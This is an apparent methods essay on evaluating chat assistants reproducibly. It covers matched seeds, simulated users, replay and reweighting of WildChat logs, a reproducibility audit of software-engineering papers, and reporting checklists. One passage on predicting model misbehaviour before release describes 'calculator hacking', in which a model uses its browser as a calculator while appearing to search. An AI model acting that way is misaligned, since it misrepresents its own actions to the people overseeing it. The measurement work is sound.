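The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if conditions that raise one score tend to raise the other, and zero if the runs are independent. If both scores have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed compared with independent runs. If the correlation is negative, matching gives the difference a higher variance than independent runs would.

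In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found that matching seeds greatly increased precision in a simulated economy of 100 households. A learning program set taxes, with or without a universal basic income, and Sharma ran both versions on the same 22 seeds. When the program aimed for both high output and low inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by 0.039 (95% interval: a fall of 0.027 to 0.052). Ignoring the matching widened the interval, which then ran from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018. Independent runs would have needed a sample about 21 times as large for the same precision. Sharma suggests that the seed may largely determine which of a few tax regimes the program settles on, with or without the basic income.

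In conversations, most of the gain comes from matching personas and tasks. Suppose both assistants have an 80% chance of success on half the combinations of persona and task, and a 20% chance on the other half. A single pass-fail score then has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between the two halves.

| What the two conversations share | Covariance | Variance of the difference |
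|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Persona and task | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Giving both assistants the same personas and tasks reduces the number of conversations needed by 36%. A seed can select the matching set, but a fixed list works just as well. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) derives the same rule for agents whose tools sometimes fail at random. Giving two runs the same schedule of failures removes the variance due to differences between schedules. It leaves the variance due to the agents' own random choices, including how they happen to react to a failure.

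Using the same seed to sample the simulated user's words usually adds little. The two assistants are likely to write different first replies, so the simulated user answers different texts. The same random number, say 0.72, might then select "train" in one conversation and "budget" in the other, so sharing it no longer exposes both assistants to the same random variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even two runs of the same coding agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Matching these seeds would therefore hardly change the remaining variance of 0.32 in the example.

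Personas can fail to match even when two assistants are tested with the same seed. An ordinary random number generator produces numbers in sequence, so if one assistant writes three more tokens, every later step may get a different number. If the same generator also selects the next persona, the two assistants get different personas from then on. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic and a vaccine that has no effect. Checking whether the vaccine protects someone uses up a random number, which changes later infections and recoveries.

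Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "persona 12, task 3, turn 2", so that the order in which the program reaches the events doesn't matter. Using separate generators for personas, tasks and wording is simpler, but the numbers within each generator can still stop matching between runs. Neither method prevents user drift. The 30-year-old man can have the same persona and random numbers with both coaches and still become an athlete with only one of them.

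Matching the word choices works for very similar models and short answers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models the same random numbers on multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. Comparing two Llama models of different sizes took 40% fewer samples than with separate random numbers, at the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models and disappeared for very different ones. The method requires models with the same vocabulary and access to their token probabilities, which rules out most comparisons between commercial assistants.

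Matching the random numbers across models leaves the average difference in their scores unchanged, but it can change how often one model wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from six related Llama models. The original 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it shared first place when the random numbers were independent, but with matched numbers the two tied more often and the original ranked first alone. Researchers who report win rates should therefore state whether they matched the random numbers.

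### Why totals repeat when individual conversations do not

Even with the same persona, task and models, a second run of a simulation gives different conversations. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects the results. The benchmark gives a model a long persona and checks whether its behaviour fits one or more traits that the task never mentions. For example, a model playing a vegan asks for dinner ideas while the other speaker keeps suggesting fish or meat. The 2,460 tasks use surveys, chats, websites and desktop programs. Two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, attempted every task three times.

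The totals varied little. The standard deviation of a model's pass rate across the three runs was at most 2.0 points for each type of task. In the 565 chats, it was 0.7 points for Sol, which passed 71.9% on average, and 0.4 for Luna, which passed 60.1%. Agreement on individual chats was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 for Sol and 0.47 for Luna. Kappa compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

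κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two runs that each pass 60.1% of tasks at random would agree on 52% of them (0.601² + 0.399²). A kappa of 0.47 therefore means that Luna's runs agreed on about 75% of the chats, and that about 140 of the 565 changed between pass and fail.

These changes mostly cancel in the total. If each of the 140 is equally likely to go either way, the number of passes typically changes by √140, or about 12, which is only 2 percentage points. The total is stable because it sums many small, independent random effects. It would be just as stable if every simulated user drifted in the same way in each run.

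A comparison between models can be imprecise even when the totals are stable. Sol led Luna in every run on all four types of task, but its lead in the chats was 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 15.0. That interval also accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

Agreement was higher on websites and desktop programs, with kappas from 0.63 to 0.75. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the other speaker in the chats, whose replies also vary at random. The grading may contribute too, since a language model judged the chats while fixed rules checked most other tasks. Grading the same stored chats several times would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge.

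Results for individual tasks need more caution than totals. Based on the figures above, nearly a third of the chats that Luna failed in one run would pass in the next with no change to the model. A developer who edits the prompt and reruns only the failures therefore has to rerun them with the old prompt too.

Coding agents' total scores also vary less than their results on individual tasks. In one configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview's score stayed close to its average of 34.4% from run to run, but in five attempts at each task, the model would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time.

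## Reusing interaction logs to evaluate a different model

Researchers who don't want to rely on simulated users can reuse real requests from an interaction log, and everyone who downloads the log starts from the same data. The best-known public log is *WildChat*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built by giving people free access to ChatGPT models if they agreed to share their conversations.

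As in the replays by Li and colleagues, the recorded messages are replies to the old assistant, not the new one. If assistant A suggested the train and the future assistant C suggests the bus, the next recorded message still asks about the train fare. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) calls this problem policy mismatch.

Researchers have three main ways to use a log despite this.

| Method | What happens | Main assumption |
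|---|---|---|
| Single-turn replay | The new assistant writes one reply to a logged history | Histories from the old assistant resemble those the new one would meet |
| Reweighting | Researchers give some logged conversations more weight than others | The old assistant sometimes wrote what the new one would write, with known probabilities |
| Simulated continuation | A simulated user and the new assistant continue from a logged opening | The simulated user reacts as the real person would have |

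### Scoring one reply to a fixed history

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used single-turn replay at OpenAI to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team applied the same check to real conversations with the new model.

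Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

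To test whether the old histories caused such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer histories from its own deployment. Any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the test environment, for example tools that behaved differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. The GPT-5.2 histories alone would not have made any estimate wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. This supports replay for consecutive models in one series, which probably write similar replies. It doesn't show that replay can predict whether people finish their tasks, since the team scored only one reply at a time.

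In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the test with about 100,000 two- to three-year-old WildChat conversations. The estimated rate was within a factor of 11 of the real rate for 95% of the predictions. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so the old assistant had little chance to influence them.

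Old replies can matter much more in longer conversations. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, took five role-playing conversations of more than 20 turns and rewrote the character's side in a better and a worse style, keeping the plot and the user's messages the same. Four models then wrote replies at 20 points in each conversation. The replies averaged 4.64 on a five-point scale after the better history and 4.30 after the worse one. GPT-5.1's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro more than doubled, from 0.37 points after the better history to 0.84 after the worse one.

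The overall pass rate can stay fairly stable even when individual results depend on which model produced the conversation history. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversations in which a simulated user's requirements change. The pass rate was 36.5% when the simulated user reacted to the model, 35.0% when the team replayed recorded user messages, and 32.5% when the whole history was fixed. The team then chose cases that one model had passed and another had failed. When the failing model received the passing model's history, it passed 62.5% of the time. When the passing model received the failing model's history, it failed 60.4% of the time. Reusing a model's own earlier history changed no results. These rates apply only to cases where the models disagreed, which are the cases that determine which model ranks higher.

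### Reweighting whole conversations

Off-policy evaluation keeps each logged conversation intact, so every user message still follows the reply it answered. Researchers estimate the new assistant's average score by giving more weight to conversations that it would have been more likely to produce than the logged assistant was.

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of all its messages. If people react to a text in the same way whichever model wrote it, the probabilities of the user's messages are the same for both assistants and cancel. The weight then depends only on the assistant's replies:

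w = Πₜ [π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)]

Here aₜ is the assistant's reply at turn t, hₜ is the conversation up to that point, and π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old assistants would give that reply. The estimate is the average of w × R over the log, where R is a conversation's score.

Suppose that only two replies are possible at each turn. The old assistant chose each with probability 0.5, and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The weight for one turn is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 or 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is

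0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36

Over ten turns, the average squared weight is 1.36¹⁰, or about 21.6. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² ≈ n / 21.6

A log of 1,000 conversations therefore gives about as much information as 46 conversations with the new assistant. If the invented study's 120 conversations with A had ten turns each, they would give as much as five or six. About 17% of the conversations account for 88% of the total weight. A conversation that contains the new assistant's preferred reply at all ten turns has a weight of 110, while one that contains it at five turns has a weight of 0.1.

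Researchers often cap the weights to make the estimate more stable, as the survey *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) describes. In the example, a cap of 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 150. But it would remove 27% of the total weight, all from the conversations most typical of the new assistant, and so bias the estimate towards the old assistant.

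Real replies are much less favourable than this example because each one is a long series of choices. If the average squared weight were only 1.01 per token, the average for a whole reply of 200 tokens would be 7.3, and for ten such replies together it would be about 440 million.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on single replies to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They used the replies of Llama 3.3 70B as the log and estimated the scores of four other configurations. For three of these, which used a larger model or different instructions, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. The fourth was the same model with a different seed, so its effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. This suggests that the probabilities used for reweighting were unreliable.

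Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to poor coverage, since the old model had rarely written the kind of reply that the new ones typically write. When they had every configuration write new replies and used a sample of GPT-5's scores to correct those of a cheap grader, they ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

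Reweighting needs the new model's probability of producing the old model's reply, which hosted services often do not provide. Some return no probabilities, and others return them only for text that the model has just written. With a reasoning model, researchers would also have to average over all the hidden reasoning that could have led to the reply. If the old assistant ran at temperature 0, it had almost no chance of writing anything else, so the log can't show how people would have responded to other replies.

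Reweighting is more practical when the assistant chooses from a short list of options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluated rules for choosing a coach's tool and style, using the log to estimate how likely the old system was to make each choice. It treated each turn separately, which avoids multiplying probability ratios across turns but ignores how one choice affects the rest of the conversation. The results are therefore not presented as unbiased estimates of a rule's long-term value.

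### Continuing a logged opening with a simulated user

If researchers can run the new assistant, they can let a simulated user continue the conversation after a real opening. The simulated user's messages then fit the new replies, but the result depends on how realistically it reacts. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) warns that a simulator's errors accumulate from turn to turn.

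A log lets researchers compare the first simulated message with what the person wrote. The November 2026 study *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* did this with WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Five models each received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model that was not told who wrote each message then judged whether the message expressed doubt about what the assistant said, rejected it, or insisted on the user's position.

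| Who wrote the next message | Objected after a challenge | Objected after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The rows for people and Luna cover 1,777 conversations, and those for the Claude models cover about 195. Luna's difference was 12 points smaller than people's, with a 95% interval from 8 to 17. An assistant that contradicts its users would therefore seem to provoke no more objections from Luna than one that agrees with them. Opus and Sonnet objected far too often, but did react to being challenged.

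Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. Luna objected 21% of the time after challenges that a language model judged correct, and 49% of the time after those it judged incorrect. The figures for people were 19% and 24%. In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, disputed it.

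The size of Luna's gap depends on what counts as an objection. After a challenge, 21% of Luna's messages said the assistant had misunderstood the request, compared with 6% of people's. In a sample of these messages, about half were really insisting on the same point. Counting that share as objections shrinks the gap to 5 to 8 points, and counting all the messages about misunderstanding removes it.

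Giving Luna examples of real users' replies in similar situations didn't make its objections depend more on being challenged. Instructing it to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, brought that dependence close to the human level. But these instructions worked mostly by stopping Luna from correcting the position it was playing, and it still disputed challenges it judged to be wrong.

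A log is a useful standard because the people in it were asking for their own reasons, not playing a part. Researchers can compare averages, but the log records only one continuation of each opening, so they can't tell how a particular person might otherwise have replied. It also contains no reply from people who left, which happened slightly more often after a challenge. Counting leaving as not objecting increased Luna's gap to 17 points in a random subset of 300 conversations.

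The human rates are also specific to this sample, which was selected for unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, people objected only 8% to 10% of the time. The challenges were not randomly assigned either, so people who received them may already have held more disputed opinions. The result also depends on the judge. With a different judge, there was almost no gap for Luna on a subset of 100 conversations.

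Researchers can also use logs to train simulators. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that a model trained on real users' messages generally behaved more like real users than other simulators did. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate simulator for each of five people, using about 800 of that person's messages. A judge shown a real and a simulated message mistook the simulated one for the real one 56% of the time, compared with 18% for a prompted model. But all five people had talked to the same assistant, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the test can't show whether the simulators would react as those people would to the 16 models the team then evaluated.

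### Whose conversations are in the log

All three methods give results for the people who appear in the log. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat's chatbots were free and needed no account, which may have attracted people in countries where ChatGPT is banned or people who wanted to produce prohibited content.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the periods they studied, simple factual questions made up 49% of Copilot's tasks and 17% of WildChat's, while writing text made up 12% of Copilot's and 55% of WildChat's. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most frequent users. The later WildChat data also contained many prompts that shared identical templates and looked automated.

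Other ways of collecting logs select different people. *ShareChat* (2025) contains conversations that users chose to publish, which probably leaves out many embarrassing or useless ones. In *EduWild* (2026), a collection from chatbots that teachers built, 741 of the 1,726 conversations came from the teachers themselves. The study excluded these from its analysis of failures because the teachers were mostly testing their chatbots.

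Users may also choose which model they talk to. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise writing, picks a concise model and rates it highly. The model's average rating in the log then partly reflects who chose it. They prove that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, combined with replay, is enough to correct this. The experiment measures how people score different replies, and replay shows which replies each model gives. The log only makes the estimate more precise. Their proof covers single replies and fails for longer conversations, in which the user's preferences also affect what the model writes next.

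Counting a frequent user's conversations as independent makes intervals too narrow. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 network addresses from WildChat because they had too many conversations or appeared in too many countries or languages. These were less than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about a fifth of the conversations, some 677,000. If each address were one person with 218 conversations, and the results of any two had a correlation of only 0.05, they would be worth

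677,000 / (1 + 217 × 0.05) ≈ 57,000

independent conversations. Researchers can allow for this by resampling users instead of conversations. When the study of objections did so, Luna's gap stayed at 12 points, and with only one conversation per user it was 15. However, WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled network address. A university's address may combine hundreds of people, while someone whose address changes counts as several.

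### Missing settings and deleted conversations

To replay a log fairly, researchers need to know what the old assistant received besides the visible messages. WildChat records the model's name and the time of each conversation, according to its Hugging Face page. But its chatbots used OpenAI's API, and Ai2 notes that GPT-4's replies through the API could misidentify the model as GPT-3, while its replies on ChatGPT's website gave the correct version. Ai2 suggests that a hidden system prompt on the website may explain the difference.

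Conversations shared from commercial products usually lack the system prompt, and often the exact model version. If a new assistant gives better replies than the logged ones, researchers can't tell whether the model or the missing system prompt made the difference. If the old model is still available, they can check by having it answer its logged histories again, as Williams and colleagues did. EduWild avoids much of this problem because it stores each chatbot's system prompt, model and attached files.

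Logs can also change after publication. *Trust No Bot* found personal and sensitive information in WildChat, although its users had agreed to share their conversations. Hugging Face's *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 shared conversations that grows every week, requires anyone using the dataset to delete conversations that the maintainers report as removed. A team that downloads the collection a year later may therefore be unable to recompute a published result exactly. Naming the dataset's revision, as the study of objections does, identifies the version used but can't restore withdrawn conversations. Deletions can also bias the remaining sample, because people probably ask to remove conversations about their health or finances more often than conversations about weekend plans.

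## Attempts to rerun published studies, and what reporting guidelines require

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined whether published studies could be reproduced from the material released with them. They looked at 85 papers with language-model experiments from the 2024 editions of ICSE and ASE, two leading software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team got only five of the 18 to run, and reproduced two of those in part and none in full.

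The true rate for the field is probably lower. Of the 108 ASE papers with language-model experiments, the auditors took only the seven with an ACM badge for their research materials, expecting those to be the best prepared. However, they didn't ask the original authors for help, because they thought it could bias the results, so some of the 64 failures might have been easy to fix with an email.

### Why most of the studies would not run

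Thirty-five of the 85 papers came with no code or data, and another 15 came with too little to reconstruct the experiment. The papers themselves often left out details that a second team would need.

| Detail | Papers that gave it, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 77 |
| Prompts or prompt templates | 50 |
| Temperature | 29 |
| Treatment of inputs too long for the model | 22 |
| Other sampling settings | 14 |

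Among the 18 promising papers, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified versions of software libraries, each affecting six papers. Five papers had faulty code, such as file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. Five depended on retired models, but two of those were among the five papers that the team could still run in part. Of the 13 that the team could not run at all, only three depended on a retired model, and two of those also had faulty code. Using open-weight models would therefore have made few of these studies runnable.

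The five that did run cost about $590 in fees to OpenAI. The table gives one result from each.

| What the model did | Published result | Middle 95% of the repeated results | Verdict on the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate Python programs into other languages (% correct) | 79.9 | 45.6 to 55.3 | Not reproduced |
| Summarize PHP code (score) | 19.99 | 16.6 to 17.0 | Not reproduced |
| Write text-search patterns (score for equivalence to the correct one) | 11.8 | 7.5 to 9.2 | Not reproduced |
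| Find security flaws (precision, %) | 75.2 | 53.1 to 81.5 | Partly reproduced |
| Sort the entries of a system log (score) | 0.968 | 0.971 to 0.990 | Partly reproduced |

Random sampling can't explain the gap of more than 25 points in the translation study, since none of the repeats scored above 56%. The original paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so the auditors had to choose one, and they also had to rebuild the software environment for running the translated programs. A difference in either could have lowered the scores, and the audit can't separate the two effects.

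The summarization study is more worrying because its conclusion changed. It had proposed adding extra information about the code to the prompt. In the repeats, this still helped slightly with Java, but it made the summaries of Python and PHP worse than the simpler prompt did. The auditors again had to guess the model version, this time for GPT-3.5, and they suspect that a newer version needs different prompts.

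For the text-search patterns, 21 of the 26 published values lay outside the range of the repeats, although trends such as better results with more attempts remained. This paper did name its model, a GPT-3.5 version from June 2023, but the released code did not, so the auditors used a later version. They also had to rebuild the missing scoring program from its description. The published package no longer gives the published numbers, but this is weak evidence against the original experiment.

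### What the 30 repetitions can show

The auditors ran each experiment 30 times or until the cost approached $500. They stopped the translation study after 15 runs because each run cost about $30. They considered a published value likely to be reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of the repeated results.

Noisy measures pass this rule more easily than stable ones. In the security study, precision with one prompt ranged from 50% to 82% between runs, so a published figure of 55% would have passed, just as the actual 75.2% did. The log study's 0.968 failed although it was only 0.003 below the interval. A reader who needs to know whether the program works would care much more about the large differences in precision than about the 0.003 gap.

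The rule also makes full reproduction unlikely for a study with many results. If the original result were just one more run of an unchanged system, it would fall outside the full range of 30 repeats with a probability of 2/31, or about 6%. The log study had 32 such results. If they were independent, the chance that all 32 would fall inside the range is

(29/31)³² ≈ 12%

Even a perfectly repeatable study would therefore usually fail to qualify as "fully reproduced" by this standard. Still, 25 of 32 inside the interval is fewer than expected if chance were the only cause of misses, though most of the misses were small.

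More repetitions would not have settled the larger discrepancies, because they measure how much one version of a model varies on a fixed set of tasks, and most of the doubt is about which version the original authors used. For most of the papers, the auditors reran only some of the experiments, to save money or because parts no longer worked. They also excluded every paper that didn't use an OpenAI model, so the audit can't show whether studies with open-weight models are easier to rerun.

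### Badges for research materials

ACM's "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" badge means reviewers found a paper's materials complete, documented and in working order. About a year after the conferences, four of the 16 papers with this badge in the audit had incomplete materials, three had materials that didn't work, and one lacked sufficient instructions.

Some of these packages may have worked when the reviewers tried them, because software can stop working when the libraries it depends on change. Missing files are harder to explain this way, because most of the packages had not changed since 2024, according to a preliminary check by Angermeir and colleagues. A package that is incomplete now was therefore probably incomplete when it received the badge. ACM leaves the details of the review to each conference, and the auditors recommend stricter and more uniform rules, including a requirement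 to list all the software that each package needs.

### Studies with people

The audited experiments gave models fixed tasks, so nobody had to recruit new participants to rerun them. Results from people are harder to repeat. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites large projects in the social and behavioural sciences in which only about half of published claims held up with new data. The new effects were typically less than half the original size, as expected from the earlier calculations on small studies.

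Other researchers in these projects reanalysed the original data with different but defensible methods. They reached the same qualitative conclusion 74% of the time but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time. Success at one kind of repetition was almost unrelated to success at another. Publishing perfect data and code makes recomputation easy, but it gives readers little evidence about whether new participants would behave the same way.

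*Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers involving language models from the 2020 to 2024 CHI conferences. In some, the model powered a new tool for participants, while in others it analysed data or simulated users. Researchers often raised concerns about validity and reproducibility, yet they overwhelmingly studied closed models.

Admitting a problem in a limitations section doesn't help anyone rerun the study, but it is better than leaving the problem out. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 72 papers on security and software engineering that found at least one pitfall specific to language models in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found.

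Pang and colleagues classified papers by subject, the role of the model, type of contribution and stated limitations, whereas the auditors checked whether each paper gave its model version and settings. The review also probably missed some papers. The team searched titles and abstracts, then read 200 of the rejected papers and found one that belonged in the review. At that rate, about 20 of the roughly 3,900 rejected papers would belong. The one they found mentioned GPT-4 only once, in its methods section, and authors can easily leave such minor uses undocumented.

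### What the guidelines ask for

Several groups have written guidelines to prevent these gaps. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents GUIDE-LLM, whose 14 items cover models used as research tools, simulated participants or chat partners. The software-engineering guidelines by Baltes and colleagues separate what researchers must report from what they should. *Principles and Guidelines* has 33 guidelines for designing and reporting trials that give some people access to AI at random.

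| Item | GUIDE-LLM (Feuerriegel and colleagues) | Software engineering (Baltes and colleagues) | Randomized trials (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version and date of access | Exact version and study dates required; checksum or fingerprint recommended | Version, kept fixed during the trial |
| Settings | All relevant ones, such as temperature and seed | Those the researchers set are required; defaults recommended | Model parameters |
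| Prompts | Exact text and any system instructions | All required, except confidential parts | Shared with the other study materials |
| Number of runs | One of the settings | Repeats recommended, with a reason for their number | Power analysis for the number of people; no rule for model runs |
| Participants | Consent and handling of personal data | How participants' own prompts were collected (recommended) | Population, experience with AI, sample size, exclusions and dropouts |
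| Transcripts | Optional | Recommended; required for studies of how people use commercial tools, if privacy allows | Chat logs recommended as data; anonymized data shared |
| Updates during the study | No separate item | Version and date of use; anything hidden by the provider acknowledged | Check whether updates affect the results |

The invented study with twenty participants would need more than one of these guidelines. A team that completed GUIDE-LLM would describe its models well but wouldn't have to state how many people took part or dropped out. The trial guidelines cover participants thoroughly but have no rule on how often to repeat a simulated conversation. The team would also have to give separate GUIDE-LLM answers for assistant A, assistant B, the simulated user and the grader, because each has a different task.

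Medical researchers have dealt with model updates most directly. *Principles and Guidelines* describes SPIRIT-AI, a standard for planning clinical trials of AI that requires researchers to state in advance how they will handle updates to the model. CONSORT-AI, the matching standard for reporting results, also covers versions and update policies. Both are written for medical products that stay largely the same throughout a trial, so they fit commercial chat assistants poorly. According to Feuerriegel and colleagues, TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for language models in health care, covers model versions, fine-tuning, human oversight and the patient population, but many of its items don't suit a study in which a model plays a participant or labels emotions in text.

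The guidelines also disagree about which prompts to publish. Baltes and colleagues want all of them published. They contrast this with guidelines for human-computer interaction by Navarro and colleagues, which recommend publishing prompts according to how central each one is to the paper's claims, partly to save time and space. Selective publication is reasonable for a paper about how people experience a tool, but risky for a comparison of assistants, because a minor instruction to the simulated user or the grader can change which assistant scores higher.

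None of GUIDE-LLM's 14 items covers software library versions, which were one of the two most common problems in the audit. Its item on code sharing would have identified papers that shared no code, but a team can answer "yes" and still leave out a file. These are ordinary software problems, which are easy to miss when writing a checklist about language models.

### One completed form

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) includes a completed GUIDE-LLM form. In the study, 968 people chatted with a language model that played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job. Between conversations, some participants got written feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos, some got both, and the rest got neither. A model then scored how well each person had expressed empathy. Of the people with the AI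 coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those without any training.

The form makes clear what another team could do with the study.

| Task | What the form provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the results | Anonymized data and analysis code | Nothing obvious |
| Grade the conversations again | Transcripts | The grader's exact version |
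| Rerun the chat partner and coach | Prompts and a temperature of 0 | Exact version, date of access and seed |
| Replicate with new people | Prompts for the partner and coach | A way to obtain the same model |

The form gives the model for the partner, coach and grader only as "gpt-4o", although the instructions printed beside that item are to give a dated version rather than a general name. OpenAI released GPT-4o versions dated May and November 2024, among others, and the band-gap tests described earlier suggest that switching versions can change results considerably. The form also omits the date of access, which might have allowed readers to work out which version was used. The researchers were careful and shared far more than most, so printed instructions are evidently not enough to prevent this mistake.

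Two other answers on the form are also incomplete. Kumar and colleagues compared their participants with simulated supporters played by four models, but the form leaves out three of them: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Under human validation, the form cites earlier research showing that models can score empathy reliably, but omits better evidence from the paper itself. Kumar and colleagues had 150 people compare pairs of conversations from this study, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the model's scores.

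The form still helps readers judge the result, because it shows that GPT-4o both coached and graded participants. They may therefore have learned, in part, to write what GPT-4o scores highly. The comparison by people makes it less likely that this explains the whole improvement. Because the transcripts are public, another team could have people or a different model grade all 2,904 conversations without the original GPT-4o.

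Kumar and colleagues shared those transcripts voluntarily, as GUIDE-LLM lists them only as an optional item.

### How experts chose the items

The 14 items come from a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds. A core team drafted 29 items, which 68 researchers rated. After merging some and deleting one, the team put 22 to a yes-or-no vote of 80 researchers and kept those with more than two thirds in favour. All voters supported reporting the exact model version, and 98.8% supported reporting the exact prompts. Conversation transcripts received 66.2%, one vote too few to be included.

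Despite that vote, the experts may still have thought transcripts important. Several told the organizers that they had rejected useful items because these applied only to some studies. The vote was about what suits all of behavioural science, so it is a poor guide for studies in which people talk to an assistant. For those studies, transcripts are probably the most valuable item on the list, since other researchers can analyse them after the model is no longer available.

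The process had other weaknesses, many of which Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge. The experts added no items to those the core team wrote. The organizers offered co-authorship to everyone who took part, so the people who judged the checklist are also its authors. Of the 80 voters, 68 worked in North America or Europe. Voters could not abstain in the final round, even on items outside their field.

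Baltes and colleagues developed their guidelines through discussions among 22 researchers, each of whom had to endorse every recommendation. *Principles and Guidelines* adapts established rules from medicine, psychology and other fields. It acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

Agreement among experienced researchers is a reasonable basis for requiring items such as the model version, which a rerun needs, but a weaker one for demanding rules about study design. *Principles and Guidelines* asks for a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, and for samples large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Meeting both requirements with two separate groups and 80% power takes about 330 to 590 people in total, while the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had 110. In the invented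 study, B's lead would have to reach 24 percentage points instead of 17 to count as significant. A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but in small studies it also causes significant estimates to exaggerate the true effect even more.

### Whether checklists and sharing rules work

The best evidence concerns rules about sharing data. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a 2026 study by Miske and colleagues in which journals that required data sharing published more reproducible results. It concludes that the practices it recommends have empirical support, which is too broad because the finding supports only one of the 33 practices and concerns repeating an analysis rather than rerunning a model or recruiting new people. If the finding rests on a comparison between journals, those with strict rules may also attract more careful authors.

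Sharing data and code makes mistakes easier to find. The same guidelines cite a study of articles in economics and political science, fields that require such sharing, in which about a quarter of the articles contained serious coding errors. The requirement had not prevented the errors, but other researchers could detect and correct them.

The audit is too small to show whether better reporting helps. Angermeir and colleagues found no link between successful reproduction and features such as a badge or an exact model version, but they had only two partial successes and three failures. Even if a feature had been present in both partial successes and none of the failures, that pattern would occur by chance one time in ten. Two of the auditors also helped write the software-engineering guidelines, so an independent team would be better placed to test them.

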